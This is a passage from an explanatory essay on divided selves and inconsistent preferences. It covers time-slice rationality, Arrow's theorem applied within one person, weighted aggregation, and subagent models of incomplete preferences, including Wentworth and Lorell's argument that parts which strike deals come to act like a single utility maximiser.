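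This explains how people can resist temptation without a padlock, and why a single lapse can be damaging. If Irene eats the cheesecake tonight, she has less reason to believe that she will resist tomorrow, and so less to gain from resisting at all. It also explains why exceptions such as "only because it's my birthday" are appealing. They let her eat the cake without weakening the precedent, as long as she doesn't make them too often. For Ainslie, the inconsistency is between successive selves who have the same interests at stake, each of whom wants the others to behave better than it does.

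All three models predict that people will sometimes lock up their food, so we can't tell from Irene's padlock which is right. But if, without the padlock, she resists more easily when she thinks of tonight as the first of many nights, that supports Ainslie's account.

### Whether reason binds one moment to another

Treating Irene at ten and Irene at midnight as separate selves doesn't settle whether reason requires them to agree. Derek Parfit doubted that it does. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he considered someone who thinks she has reason to serve her own aims but none to serve other people's. Since her reasons already depend on *who* she is, Parfit asked why they shouldn't also depend on *when* it is, so that she has reason to serve her present aims but not the ones she will have at sixty. He still thought that seriously neglecting one's own future could be morally wrong, much like harming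 someone else.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a general version of the idea in *Time-Slice Rationality*. A time-slice is a person as they are at one moment. Hedden claims that what someone ought to think at one moment never depends directly on what they think at other moments, and that their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

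The paper concerns beliefs and offers two arguments. In the first, a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original, but we can work out what the copy in Los Angeles ought to believe without settling this, because it depends only on her evidence. If so, the rules of rationality shouldn't mention identity over time. The second argument is that being rational means making sense from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind. The past matters only if it has left traces there, such as memories.

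Fickle Frank is a physicist who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything new. Hedden has to explain what is wrong with Frank when a conference of physicists with the same range of views seems quite normal. He answers that the physicists at the conference have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. Hedden thinks a given body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs, so for most of the day Frank must hold beliefs that his evidence doesn't support.

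This answer doesn't carry over well to preferences. Piper's Clyde changes all his priorities from moment to moment, but each set might be acceptable, because no evidence singles out one set as correct. Hedden mentions another possible answer to Frank, which is that a rational person at any given moment isn't disposed to abandon their present beliefs for no reason. If a similar rule held for preferences, we could fault Clyde as he is now, without comparing him with how he was an hour ago.

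The main objection to Hedden's view rests on cases in which people defeat their own aims through a series of individually sensible choices. *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2015) adapts Parfit's case of a Russian nobleman. At twenty he is a fervent leftist, but he knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a contract now that commits $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes whether or not he has signed.

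The young man prefers to sign no matter what his older self will do, because his gift will either help the left or cancel out a gift to the right. The older man prefers to give for the corresponding reason. Together they give away the whole inheritance and achieve nothing, although at both ages the nobleman would rather have kept the money than have made both gifts. One might conclude that preferences that lead to such a result must be irrational, and philosophers use the same reasoning against cyclic preferences, with a series of trades in place of the gifts.

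Hedden replies that the young and old noblemen are in a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did than if both did. Many people think that neither the individual prisoners nor the pair is irrational. Hedden sees no reason to judge the noblemen differently from the prisoners.

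He also argues that people can be at fault only for decisions that were open to them. The young man can decide whether to sign, but he can't ensure that nobody will make a gift at either age, because that also depends on a decision he will face at sixty. The best joint result was therefore never an option for him at any one time. If he *could* bind his older self, he would sign the contract, rule out the later gift and escape the trap.

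Hedden adds that the objection would count against some preferences that look harmless. In one example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to someone faster and faster, so that all the offers fit into one minute. Anyone who eats infinitely many slices goes to hell. A single slice never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so eating the next one always seems better, and a person who keeps eating goes to hell. It is hard to blame this outcome on the person's preferences, which are just to eat apple and avoid hell.

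The reply works well for the nobleman, whose values change, but less well for Irene, whose judgement and action conflict at a single moment. Hedden's view doesn't excuse that conflict. It also doesn't excuse a naive planner who announces every Sunday that he will run on Monday morning, even though he has slept in for the past thirty Mondays. His belief that he will run goes against the evidence he has on Sunday.

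Hedden also notes that one might conclude instead from the nobleman example that a rational person must be *able* to bind their later selves, and he names Korsgaard among the philosophers whose work might support this view. The fault would then be the lack of this ability rather than the preferences.

Critics say that Hedden leaves out too much of what rational people do. A review of his book *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that earning a degree takes years and requires some stable commitment to a subject. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one rule that holds over time, which is to fill in the details of one's plans. A woman who decides in January to spend May in Lisbon has to book a flight at some point. Hedden could answer that if in April she still intends to go, her intention at that time gives her a reason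 to book one. But that leaves her free to drop the plan in March for no reason, and if she did so with every plan, she would never achieve anything that takes planning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* suggests that people may be unable to avoid inconsistent choices if no large concern lasts from one period of their life to the next. People who keep their concerns but serve them badly are more puzzling. The nobleman is closer to the first group, since he has lost his old politics by sixty. Irene belongs to the second because she wants a working knee at both ten o'clock and midnight, so her sister can criticize the midnight meal by standards Irene still holds as she eats it.

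In *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, Hedden also asks how many agents there are at a single moment. He agrees that contradictory beliefs are irrational in one agent and not in two, but thinks it is sometimes unclear whether there is one agent or two. He proposes that there are vastly more agents than we usually suppose. If some of them overlap, a divided mind might contain a large agent that holds two conflicting preferences and smaller agents that hold one each. The conflict would then be both an inconsistency in the large agent and a disagreement between the smaller ones.

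### Choosing on behalf of all the selves

Even if reason doesn't bind a person's selves to one another, the person still needs a way to make decisions that will affect several of them. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2017) begins with people who expect their values to change. In one example, Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He now likes the idea, and he can't undo it if he agrees. But he knows that by the time he retires, he will want his children to have the money.

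If only Fernando's present preferences count, he should sign. Pettigrew treats him more like a committee and combines the values of his past, present and future selves in a weighted average. Suppose Fernando is forty and we count only his present and future selves. At forty he values the gift to charity at 10 and the gift to his children at 6. At sixty-five he will value them at 4 and 9. With equal weights, the gift to charity averages 7 and the gift to his children 7.5, so he shouldn't sign.

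Averaging keeps Fernando consistent only if the weights stay the same. Suppose he gives his current self a weight of 0.7 at each age and the other self 0.3. At forty, charity scores 8.2 and the children 6.9, so he signs. At sixty-five, the children score 8.1 and charity 5.8, and he wishes he hadn't signed. If the average always favours his current self, the reversal Strotz described returns.

Even fixed weights work only if we can compare how strongly two selves want something. Pettigrew devotes a chapter to this problem, and Strotz thought it arises between one person's selves at different times just as it does between different people. If we multiply both of the older Fernando's numbers by 0.7, they still describe his preferences just as well. But with equal weights, charity now wins by 6.4 to 6.15, and he should sign.

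## Consistent parts that add up to an inconsistent whole

Whether Fernando should sign away a tenth of his pension depended on both what his two selves wanted and how he combined their wishes. The same is true of parts that exist at the same time. Each part can rank the options consistently, and the rule that combines their rankings into a decision can still give the person cyclic preferences.

Suppose Samira is choosing between holidays in the Alps, Barcelona and Crete. Part of her wants exercise, part wants museums and part wants quiet:

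| Part | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Alps | Barcelona | Crete |
| Museums | Barcelona | Crete | Alps |
| Quiet | Crete | Alps | Barcelona |

### Majority rule

If Samira compares the holidays in pairs and follows the majority of her parts, she prefers the Alps to Barcelona (exercise and quiet outvote museums), Barcelona to Crete, and Crete to the Alps. Her preferences form a cycle, although no single part's preferences do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the Marquis de Condorcet discovered this pattern in voting in 1785.

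Samira can still book a holiday, but her choice will be arbitrary. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, point out that if a chooser drops each option as soon as it loses, the order of the comparisons settles the outcome. If Samira starts with the Alps and Crete, Crete wins and then loses to Barcelona. Whichever holiday she compares last will win.

The mathematician Kenneth May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that people whose preferences rest on several criteria should be expected to go round in circles like this. He asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners:

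| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that 17 of the students (27%) had cycles. All 17 chose A over B, B over C and C over A, as they would if they had counted the criteria on which each candidate was better. Of the 45 students without a cycle, 21 ranked the candidates by intelligence.

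Careless answers could also explain the shared direction. A student who ranks the candidates by any one of the criteria, but mistakenly picks the worst over the best when comparing those two, produces the same cycle. But that would be a strange mistake for someone who cares about a single criterion, since the best and the worst are the easiest to tell apart. May's explanation is therefore more likely, though the experiment was informal and the choices were hypothetical.

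Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that people can weigh a gain on one criterion against a loss on another, and are more inclined to do so once they notice a cycle. But they also show that simply counting criteria is tempting and can lead to a cycle even when the margins are large. With twelve options, this can happen even if each preferred option beats the other on eleven of twelve equally important criteria, which makes it seem obviously better.

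Giving important criteria extra votes doesn't necessarily remove the inconsistency. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, discusses the objection that criteria, unlike voters, are rarely equal, and suggests counting an important one more than once. If intelligence counts twice in May's example, A beats B and B beats C by three votes to one, but A and C tie, which still breaks transitivity. If intelligence counts three times, the preferences become transitive, but only because looks and wealth no longer affect the result.

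Majority rule gives consistent preferences when the options lie along a line and each part likes them less the further they are from its favourite. If Samira's parts disagree about how hot to make a curry, for example, none of them will rank "medium" last, though it may be nobody's favourite. Her holidays can't be put in such a line, because each of them is some part's last choice. The engineers Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued that the requirements for a design usually do fit this pattern. Gaertner replies with four designs of increasing power. Ranked by weight, their order is a, b, c, d; by power relative to weight, it is c, b, d, a; and by cost, it is d, a, b, c. Each criterion is simple, but majority rule puts a above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a.

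Even two options can cause trouble if the chooser has to count twice. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, describes a voter who compares candidates X and Y on three issues by five criteria. The table shows which candidate is better in each respect:

| Criterion | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education policy | Better on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
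| Relevant education | X | X | Y | X |
| Experience | X | Y | X | X |
| Negotiating skill | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Political network | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| **Better on most criteria** | Y | Y | Y | |

Three of the five criteria favour X, but Y is better on every issue. Nurmi concludes that the voter has no preference between the candidates. Perhaps the voter has no preference only until they decide whether to count by criterion or by issue, just as the three judges had to decide whether to vote on the contract and the breach or on the damages.

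### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid such problems. He proved that if there are at least three options and two parts, no rule meets all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the parts have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every part prefers one option to another, so does the whole.
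- No part is a dictator, meaning a part whose every strict preference becomes the whole's.
- How the whole ranks two options depends only on how the parts rank those two. (Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.)

The proof is short with two parts. Suppose Samira has only her exercise and museum parts, and her rule meets every condition except perhaps the ban on dictators. The exercise part prefers the Alps to Barcelona, and the museum part prefers Barcelona to the Alps. Suppose the rule gives Samira the exercise part's preference. Both parts prefer Barcelona to Crete, so she does too, and by transitivity she must prefer the Alps to Crete. The exercise part shares that preference, but the museum part prefers Crete to the Alps. By independence, the parts' rankings of Barcelona can't affect her choice between the Alps and Crete, so she must share the exercise part's preference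 whenever the two parts disagree in this way about the Alps and Crete.

Similar steps show that the exercise part decides Samira's preference between every pair of holidays, which makes it a dictator. If the rule favors the museum part at the start, that part becomes the dictator instead. A tie between the Alps and Barcelona doesn't prevent a dictator, because Samira would still have to prefer the Alps to Crete, and the exercise part would then decide every disagreement, including the one that was supposed to be a tie.

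Every rule for combining rankings therefore has to give something up. Majority rule doesn't always produce a ranking. The 21 students who went by intelligence had a ranking but let one criterion dictate it. The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every part's ranking and adds them up, never produces a cycle but violates independence. With three points for first place, two for second and one for last, Samira's holidays all score six. If the museum part then starts to prefer the Alps to Crete, but still likes Barcelona best, the Alps score seven and Barcelona six. This breaks the tie between the Alps and Barcelona, although no part has changed how it ranks those two.

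Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied Arrow's theorem to a single person in 1986, in an essay named after Goethe's Faust, who laments that two souls live in his breast. Robert Vienneau explains in *Faustian Agents* (2010) that a person who judges outcomes on several scales that can't be compared will not in general have a single overall ranking. Krause later used "character" to mean a person's method of choosing based on these separate rankings. On this view, two people could have the same parts but behave differently because they differ in character.

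Parts can produce a cycle without disagreeing. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder 2014) allows each of a person's identities to have gaps in its ranking. Suppose a musician with children has job offers in four cities. As a mother, she prefers Leeds to York and Bath to Hull. As a musician, she prefers York to Bath and Hull to Leeds. Neither identity has any other preferences. It seems reasonable for her to follow whichever identity has a view when the other has none, but then she prefers Leeds to York, York to Bath, Bath to Hull, and Hull to Leeds.

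Binder proves that this can't happen if, whenever one identity prefers x to y and one prefers y to z, some identity prefers x to z. The person can then prefer x to y whenever at least one identity does and none objects, and these preferences will be transitive. The mother and musician don't meet the condition because neither identity prefers Leeds to Bath.

By Arrow's theorem, every acceptable rule produces inconsistent preferences for some combination of the parts' rankings. A particular person's parts may never have such a combination, so a divided person can still be consistent.

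### Criteria that cannot change their minds

The philosopher Susan Hurley thought there was good reason to doubt that Arrow's theorem applies to a single person at all. Her paper *Supervenience and the possibility of coherence* (1985) is about people who weigh moral values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her argument, a voter might have ranked the same candidates differently, so a voting rule should work for any ranking. But a criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way. In May's example, intelligence has to rank A above B because A is more intelligent. If B were more intelligent, B would be a different candidate. So it makes no sense, she argues, to require a rule that works whatever the criteria's rankings, and without that requirement Arrow's proof fails.

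Hurley's objection is sound, but majority rule still fails on the rankings that May's criteria actually give. The objection also leaves open whether people who face many different choices can escape similar theorems. Philosophers of science have studied this question because scientists choose between theories by criteria such as simplicity and fit with the data. A theory's simplicity seems fixed, but its fit changes as new data arrive. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow’s Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, points out that Arrow's result also holds for many restricted sets of rankings, so the objection alone does not remove the threat.

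He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for the case where one criterion is fixed and the other varies. If neither criterion allows ties, some rule can meet all of Arrow's other conditions. But any three theories will include at least one pair for which a single criterion always decides.

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, agrees that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to fixed criteria but proves a related theorem that can. Suppose the options are so varied that, for every way the criteria could rank three options, the list includes three that they rank that way. Suppose also that the rule for combining the criteria is neutral, meaning that it treats two pairs of options alike whenever the criteria rank them alike. If the rule always gives a ranking and respects unanimity, one criterion must be a dictator.

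A person can avoid this result by not being neutral. Morreau doesn't think it is unscientific to give simplicity more weight in physics than in ecology, and Samira might care more about quiet when she compares beaches than when she compares cities. But then she would need more than a list of criteria and a general rule for combining them.

How much Hurley's objection matters also depends on what the parts are. It is strongest for the architect's client, whose parts are just considerations such as cost and fire safety. If the parts are agents or moods, their rankings of the same options *can* change. Irene's hunger may rank cheesecake above toast tonight and below it tomorrow, so a rule for combining her parts has to handle more than one set of rankings.

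### Adding instead of counting

Majority rule ignores how much each part cares. Suppose we know this for Samira:

| Part | Alps | Barcelona | Crete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Museums | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Quiet | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| **Sum** | **18** | **15** | **13** |

The rankings are the same as before, but the cycle is gone. Adding can never produce a cycle because it gives each option a single number.

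In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a consistent whole *must* add. His theorem concerns options that involve chance. It assumes that each part values a gamble at the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and that the whole does the same with its own values. It also assumes that the whole is indifferent between two options whenever every part is. The whole's value for an option must then be a weighted sum of the parts' values:

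W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃ (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking)

To see why, suppose there are two parts. One trip is worth 10 to the first part and 0 to the second, and another is worth 0 to the first and 10 to the second. A coin toss between the trips is worth 5 to each part, so each is indifferent between the toss and a compromise trip that gives it 5 for certain, and the whole must be indifferent too. The whole values the toss at the average of its values for the two trips, so it must value the compromise at that average as well. The same reasoning applies to other mixtures, so the whole's values must be a weighted sum of the parts' values.

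One might object that Samira could reasonably prefer the compromise, because the coin toss is sure to leave one part of her with nothing and she may want every part to get something out of the holiday. Harsanyi's assumptions rule out that preference. They also include the consistency of the whole, so his theorem describes how a divided person must choose if she is consistent. It doesn't show that any divided person is consistent.

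The theorem also doesn't specify what the weights should be. As with Fernando's two selves, rescaling one part's numbers can change the result without changing what that part prefers. If we double the museum part's numbers, the Alps score 18, Barcelona 25 and Crete 16, and Samira goes to Barcelona. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a more general theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that knowing how strongly each part prefers one option to another *on its own scale* isn't enough to escape Arrow's result. We also need some way to compare the scales.

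The rule still violates independence if we require every part's scale to run from 0 for its worst option to 10 for its best, as Samira's already do. Suppose she hears about a trip to Florence that the museum part likes twice as much as Barcelona, while the other two parts like it no better than their worst option. We must now halve the museum part's old numbers to make room for Florence at 10. Barcelona's total falls from 15 to 10 and Crete's only from 13 to 11.5, so Samira now prefers Crete to Barcelona, although no part has changed its mind about either.

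One method is to ask each part to grade every option, for example as "good" or "poor", and then rank the options by their middle grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that with an odd number of parts this meets versions of all Arrow's conditions. But "good" has to mean much the same to every part. If each part may have its own standards for awarding grades, a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies, so grading doesn't avoid the problem of comparing scales.

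Like Fernando, Samira only has to keep her weights and scales fixed to be consistent, even if the weights aren't the right ones. If the museum part counts triple when she compares the Alps with Crete but not in her other comparisons, Crete beats the Alps 19 to 18, and her preferences form a cycle again.

### Taking turns

Perhaps the parts don't combine their preferences, and which part acts depends on the situation. One forum writer describes Bob, who thinks of himself both as a good member of his family and as a vegan. Each preference is dormant most of the time. His veganism matters when he buys food, and his family loyalty matters when he visits his parents. The two clash when his family cooks him chicken for Christmas dinner.

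The writer describes the preferences as competing for Bob's attention, with more power going to the one that comes up more often and carries more weight. The losing preference persists as guilt and pushes him to make up for the decision. He may donate to an animal charity if he eats the chicken, or go out of his way to be grateful for everything else if he refuses it.

Taking turns can also produce a cycle. Samira will have the same cycle as under majority rule if comparing the Alps with Barcelona makes her think about exercise, comparing Barcelona with Crete makes her think about museums, and comparing Crete with the Alps makes her think about quiet. But if one part is in charge for a whole day, her choices can form a cycle only when someone combines different days, as happened with the adviser who taught in three buildings.

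If the parts take turns and each is in charge equally often, Samira will make each choice in the cycle two-thirds of the time, as the adviser did. Under majority rule, she would make each choice every time, apart from slips. Repeated choices can therefore help distinguish majority rule from turn-taking, even if both produce a cycle by Tversky's standard.

Guilt complicates this because it makes each choice depend on the last. If eating chicken on Sunday makes Bob more likely to refuse it on Monday, he may alternate for weeks. An observer could call that inconsistent, or could say that Bob prefers eating chicken on some days to eating it always or never. It would help to know whether Bob would endorse this pattern if he saw his week written down, or whether he regrets every meal.

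Turn-taking may not last, either. Someone discussing the forum writer's ideas gave the example of a person who drinks at a party and feels terrible the next morning. The part that wants to be productive has a reason to suppress the part that wants to drink, which cares too little about the future to defend itself in advance. In theory the productive part should eventually win, but many people keep drinking, perhaps because the part that wants to drink is hard to suppress, or because they come to see themselves as partygoers, which gives partying a long-term defence.

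### Whether parts can explain anything

With so many rules to choose from, a theory of parts could fit whatever a person does. In 2002, Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler considered a person who picks one option from every possible menu drawn from n options. They counted a set of rankings as explaining the choices if, for each menu, at least one ranking puts the chosen option above the others on that menu. They proved that n − 1 rankings are enough to explain any set of choices.

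Suppose Samira picks the Alps when all three holidays are available. When only two are available, she picks the Alps over Barcelona, Barcelona over Crete, and Crete over the Alps. Two parts are enough to explain these choices. One ranks the holidays Alps, Crete, Barcelona, which explains both times she picks the Alps. The other ranks them Barcelona, Crete, Alps, which explains the other two choices. The same method explains Herb's cycle of shares with two parts instead of three.

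The method works for any number of options. We set aside one option that the person does *not* pick from the full menu (Crete, in Samira's case). For each of the others, we write a ranking with that option first and Crete second. If she picks an option other than Crete, the ranking headed by that option explains the choice. If she picks Crete, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and a ranking headed by a missing option puts Crete above every other option on the menu.

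With ten options, there are 1,013 menus of two or more, and nine rankings can explain any set of choices from them. A theory that allows nine parts, each with its own ranking, therefore rules out no pattern of choices. But Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler also proved that as the number of options, n, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need all n − 1 rankings approaches 100%. When there are many options, a theory with only two or three parts therefore rules out most patterns, so a person's choices could prove it wrong.

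Later models restrict how the parts combine. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti (2007) studied people who apply two criteria in a fixed order, using one to draw up a shortlist and the other to choose from it. Such a person's preferences can form a cycle. But if she picks the Alps over Barcelona and over Crete, she must pick the Alps from all three. If either of two rankings could decide any choice, she could pick Barcelona from the three.

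Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen (2015) studied models in which each part has a utility function and a fixed formula combines them, sometimes taking account of what else is on the menu. Even with a fixed formula, such models can fit any choices if the number of parts is unlimited. Ambrus and Rozen therefore counted a person's "mistakes", roughly the times when removing an option she wasn't going to pick changes what she picks. For formulas that don't depend on the units of the parts' scales, they showed that five parts per mistake are nearly always enough to fit her choices. A model of this kind is therefore informative only if it sets a low limit on the number of parts beforehand.

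Turn-taking models must also specify in advance what puts each part in charge. If Bob's vegan part is in charge whenever he eats vegetables, and his family part whenever he eats chicken, nothing he eats could count against the theory. But if the theory specifies that the vegan part is in charge in the supermarket, a chicken in his basket would be evidence against it.

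## Minds in which every part has a veto

Samira could also follow a rule of preferring one option to another only when all her parts do. This rule works whatever rankings the parts have, and it makes no part a dictator. It also never produces a cycle, because if every part prefers x to y and y to z, every part prefers x to z. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out, because the theorem requires a complete ranking and this rule can leave some pairs unranked. Samira's parts disagree about every pair of holidays, so under this rule she has no preference among the three.

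A missing preference can look like a contradiction to an observer. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes someone who won't swap pepperoni pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Wentworth thinks this diner has no preference between the two and keeps whichever they already have. The diner isn't indifferent either, since an indifferent person would swap if offered a free olive, and this one wouldn't. A critic who saw both refusals might instead say that the diner prefers each pizza to the other.

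Wentworth compares the diner to a committee of two, in which each member vetoes any swap that leaves them worse off. One member wants pepperoni whether or not there are mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not there is pepperoni. The pepperoni member blocks a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, the mushroom member blocks the swap back, and neither objects to a pizza with both toppings. The committee makes the same choices as the diner. Each member has consistent preferences, and the committee breaks only the completeness rule.

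### A ranking for every part

To write this down, we give each part its own utility function, u₁, u₂ and so on:

A ≽ B exactly when u₁(A) ≥ u₁(B), u₂(A) ≥ u₂(B), and so on for every part

The school-leaver who can't choose between law and music, even when law comes with a small grant, has only one preference, which is for law with the grant over law without it. Two rankings together describe her. The first is law with the grant, then law without it, then music. The second is music, then law with the grant, then law without it. Both put law with the grant above law without it, but they disagree about how music compares with each.

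The same method works for any transitive preferences over a finite set of options. For each gap, we write two rankings that respect all the person's preferences, one with the first option higher and one with the second option higher. Mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings needed the order dimension. It is two for both the school-leaver and the diner.

Economists had worked on this idea long before. Robert Aumann published a utility theory without completeness in 1962. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026), which extends the idea to quantum theory, quotes his remark that completeness is perhaps the most questionable of utility theory's rules. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a version for gambles. It assumes that a person's preferences are transitive, that they don't jump when the chances change slightly, and that they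 stay the same if we mix both gambles with a third one in the same proportion. Under these assumptions, there is a set of utility functions such that the person finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an average utility. If the person can compare every pair of gambles, one function is enough.

None of this shows that the school-leaver has two parts. She may be a single chooser who weighs security against her love of music, or she may just know too little about law. But the veto theory does rule out cyclic preferences, however many parts we allow. By contrast, a theory in which parts take turns can fit any choices if it has enough parts. The veto theory may fail for some people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that gaps and failures of transitivity appear together in its data on choices under uncertainty, and vetoes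 can explain only the gaps.

Wentworth bets that human minds are closer to a set of negotiating parts than to a single maximiser, though he offers no experimental evidence. The idea that every part has a veto seems plausible for someone who has been meaning to change jobs for ten years. It fits Irene badly, because the part of her that wanted to diet objected at midnight and she picked up the hammer anyway. One commenter on his essay thought that only parts strong enough to block a decision have a veto over it.

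The committee model can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. He splits "New York" into two options, one for each route. Nobody can move directly from one to the other, so there is a gap between them. Splitting options also removed the cycle in Maurice's preferences, and it needs the same kind of independent evidence here.

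### What can go wrong in a gap

Suppose Omar works in an office where people swap lunches. Part of him cares about taste and part of him about health, and they score three lunches as follows:

| Lunch | Taste | Health |
|---|---|---|
| A: tinned soup | 3 | 3 |
| A-plus: fresh soup | 4 | 4 |
| B: pie | 6 | 1 |

If each part has a veto, these are the results of every possible swap:

| Swap | Taste | Health | Result |
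|---|---|---|---|
| Tinned soup for fresh soup | +1 | +1 | Omar accepts |
| Fresh soup for tinned soup | −1 | −1 | Both parts veto |
| Tinned soup for pie | +3 | −2 | Health vetoes |
| Pie for tinned soup | −3 | +2 | Taste vetoes |
| Fresh soup for pie | +2 | −3 | Health vetoes |
| Pie for fresh soup | −2 | +3 | Taste vetoes |

No single utility function fits these preferences. If we treated the gaps as ties, the pie would have the same utility as each of the soups, so the soups would have equal utility, even though both parts prefer the fresh one.

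Suppose Omar has the same preferences but treats a gap in them as permission to choose either option. He swaps his fresh soup for a pie, and then the pie for tinned soup. Neither swap goes against a preference, yet he has moved from (4,4) to (3,3). A critic can object to this without taking sides between taste and health, because the tinned soup is worse than the fresh soup on both.

Someone with cyclic preferences can lose just by following them, if they meet the wrong series of offers. Omar, by contrast, could have stopped at any point. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Sami Petersen, 2023) distinguishes traps that force a person to lose from traps that merely allow it, and Omar's trap merely allowed it.

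The veto would have protected Omar, since health would have refused the pie. But vetoes can also leave him worse off. Suppose he starts with tinned soup, one colleague offers him a pie for it, and another will trade fresh soup only for a pie. Health vetoes the pie, so Omar eats tinned soup when he could have had fresh.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a different safeguard in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Omar may choose freely in a gap, but he must never choose an option worse than one he has already turned down. If he gives up fresh soup for the pie, he can keep the pie or go back to fresh soup, but he can't end up with tinned soup. The rule never makes him act against a preference, because it only limits his choice between the pie and the tinned soup, and he has no preference between those two.

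Under this rule, two people with the same preferences and the same pie may behave differently. Omar must refuse the tinned soup because he once had fresh, while a colleague who started with the pie may accept it. An observer who didn't know what each had earlier could easily call one of them inconsistent. The rule also depends on memory, so it wouldn't protect someone as forgetful as Rex.

### Parts that agree in advance

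Wentworth later changed his mind about the committee. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, persuaded him that its members would do better to give up some of their vetoes. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

Suppose Omar will get one of two equally likely offers tomorrow. One would improve taste by 3 and worsen health by 1, and the other would improve health by 3 and worsen taste by 1. If his parts wait to see which offer arrives, one of them will veto it. If they agree today to accept either offer, each part is equally likely to gain 3 or lose 1, so each gains 1 on average.

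The original argument uses two friends who share a pizza and veto each other's toppings, but it works equally well for lunches. On half of all days, Omar has tinned soup and a colleague offers to swap it for a pie. On the other half, he has a pie and a colleague offers to swap it for fresh soup. Health vetoes the first swap and taste vetoes the second, so he eats tinned soup half the time and pie half the time. Taste averages 4.5 and health 2. If both parts give up these vetoes, he still eats pie half the time, but fresh soup replaces the tinned soup. Taste then averages 5 and health 2.5.

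If the second kind of day is twice as common as the first, this agreement lowers taste's average from the 5 it gets with vetoes to 4.67. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by leaving part of the deal to chance. Health gives up its veto, and a coin toss decides whether taste gives up its own. The average number of pies again stays the same, while taste's average rises from 5 to 5.33 and health's from 1.67 to 2.

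Wentworth and Lorell argue that a deal of this kind is available whenever someone prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. They show that if no three options are related in this way, we can treat every remaining gap as a tie and write down a utility function. So parts that keep making beneficial deals should end up acting like one utility maximiser.

Suppose the parts agree to give up one unit of health for one unit of taste on Mondays, but refuse to give up one unit of health for three units of taste on Tuesdays. By reversing both decisions, they could gain two units of taste without losing any health. The best agreements therefore trade health for taste at the same rate everywhere, which amounts to maximising a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, with the weights set by the bargaining. We can tell that a deal helps both parts without comparing their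 scales, because each part gains on its own scale.

### When the deal fails

The argument depends on several assumptions, many of which Wentworth and Lorell point out. The parts must expect the same offers. If health thinks there is a 90% chance the tasty offer will come, it expects to lose 0.6 on average from the deal, so it will refuse. Parts with different expectations might make bets with each other instead. The parts must also be far-sighted when they make the deal, although in the simple version of the argument they think only of the present when they swap.

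The parts must also keep the agreement once they know which of them has lost. If the tasty offer comes, the part that cares about health has a strong reason to bring back its veto. The parts can't enforce their agreement in court, as two friends could enforce a contract, so they would need something like Irene's padlock or Ainslie's precedents, under which breaking one agreement makes later ones less credible.

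Commenters on *Why Not Subagents?* raised other difficulties. One imagined two dying castaways and a rescue boat with room for only one. Each would agree beforehand to toss a coin, since an even chance of living is better than none, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result because he can't hope for better luck next time. Another pointed to a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that two people who keep their valuations secret will sometimes miss trades that would benefit both. Omar's parts may also miss such deals if his taste part can exaggerate how much it wants pie.

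These conditions make the argument much more convincing for a firm with good lawyers than for a mind. The argument gives a person's parts a reason to fill the gaps between them, but it doesn't address whether they can, which depends on how the person's mind works.

### Looking ahead without filling the gaps

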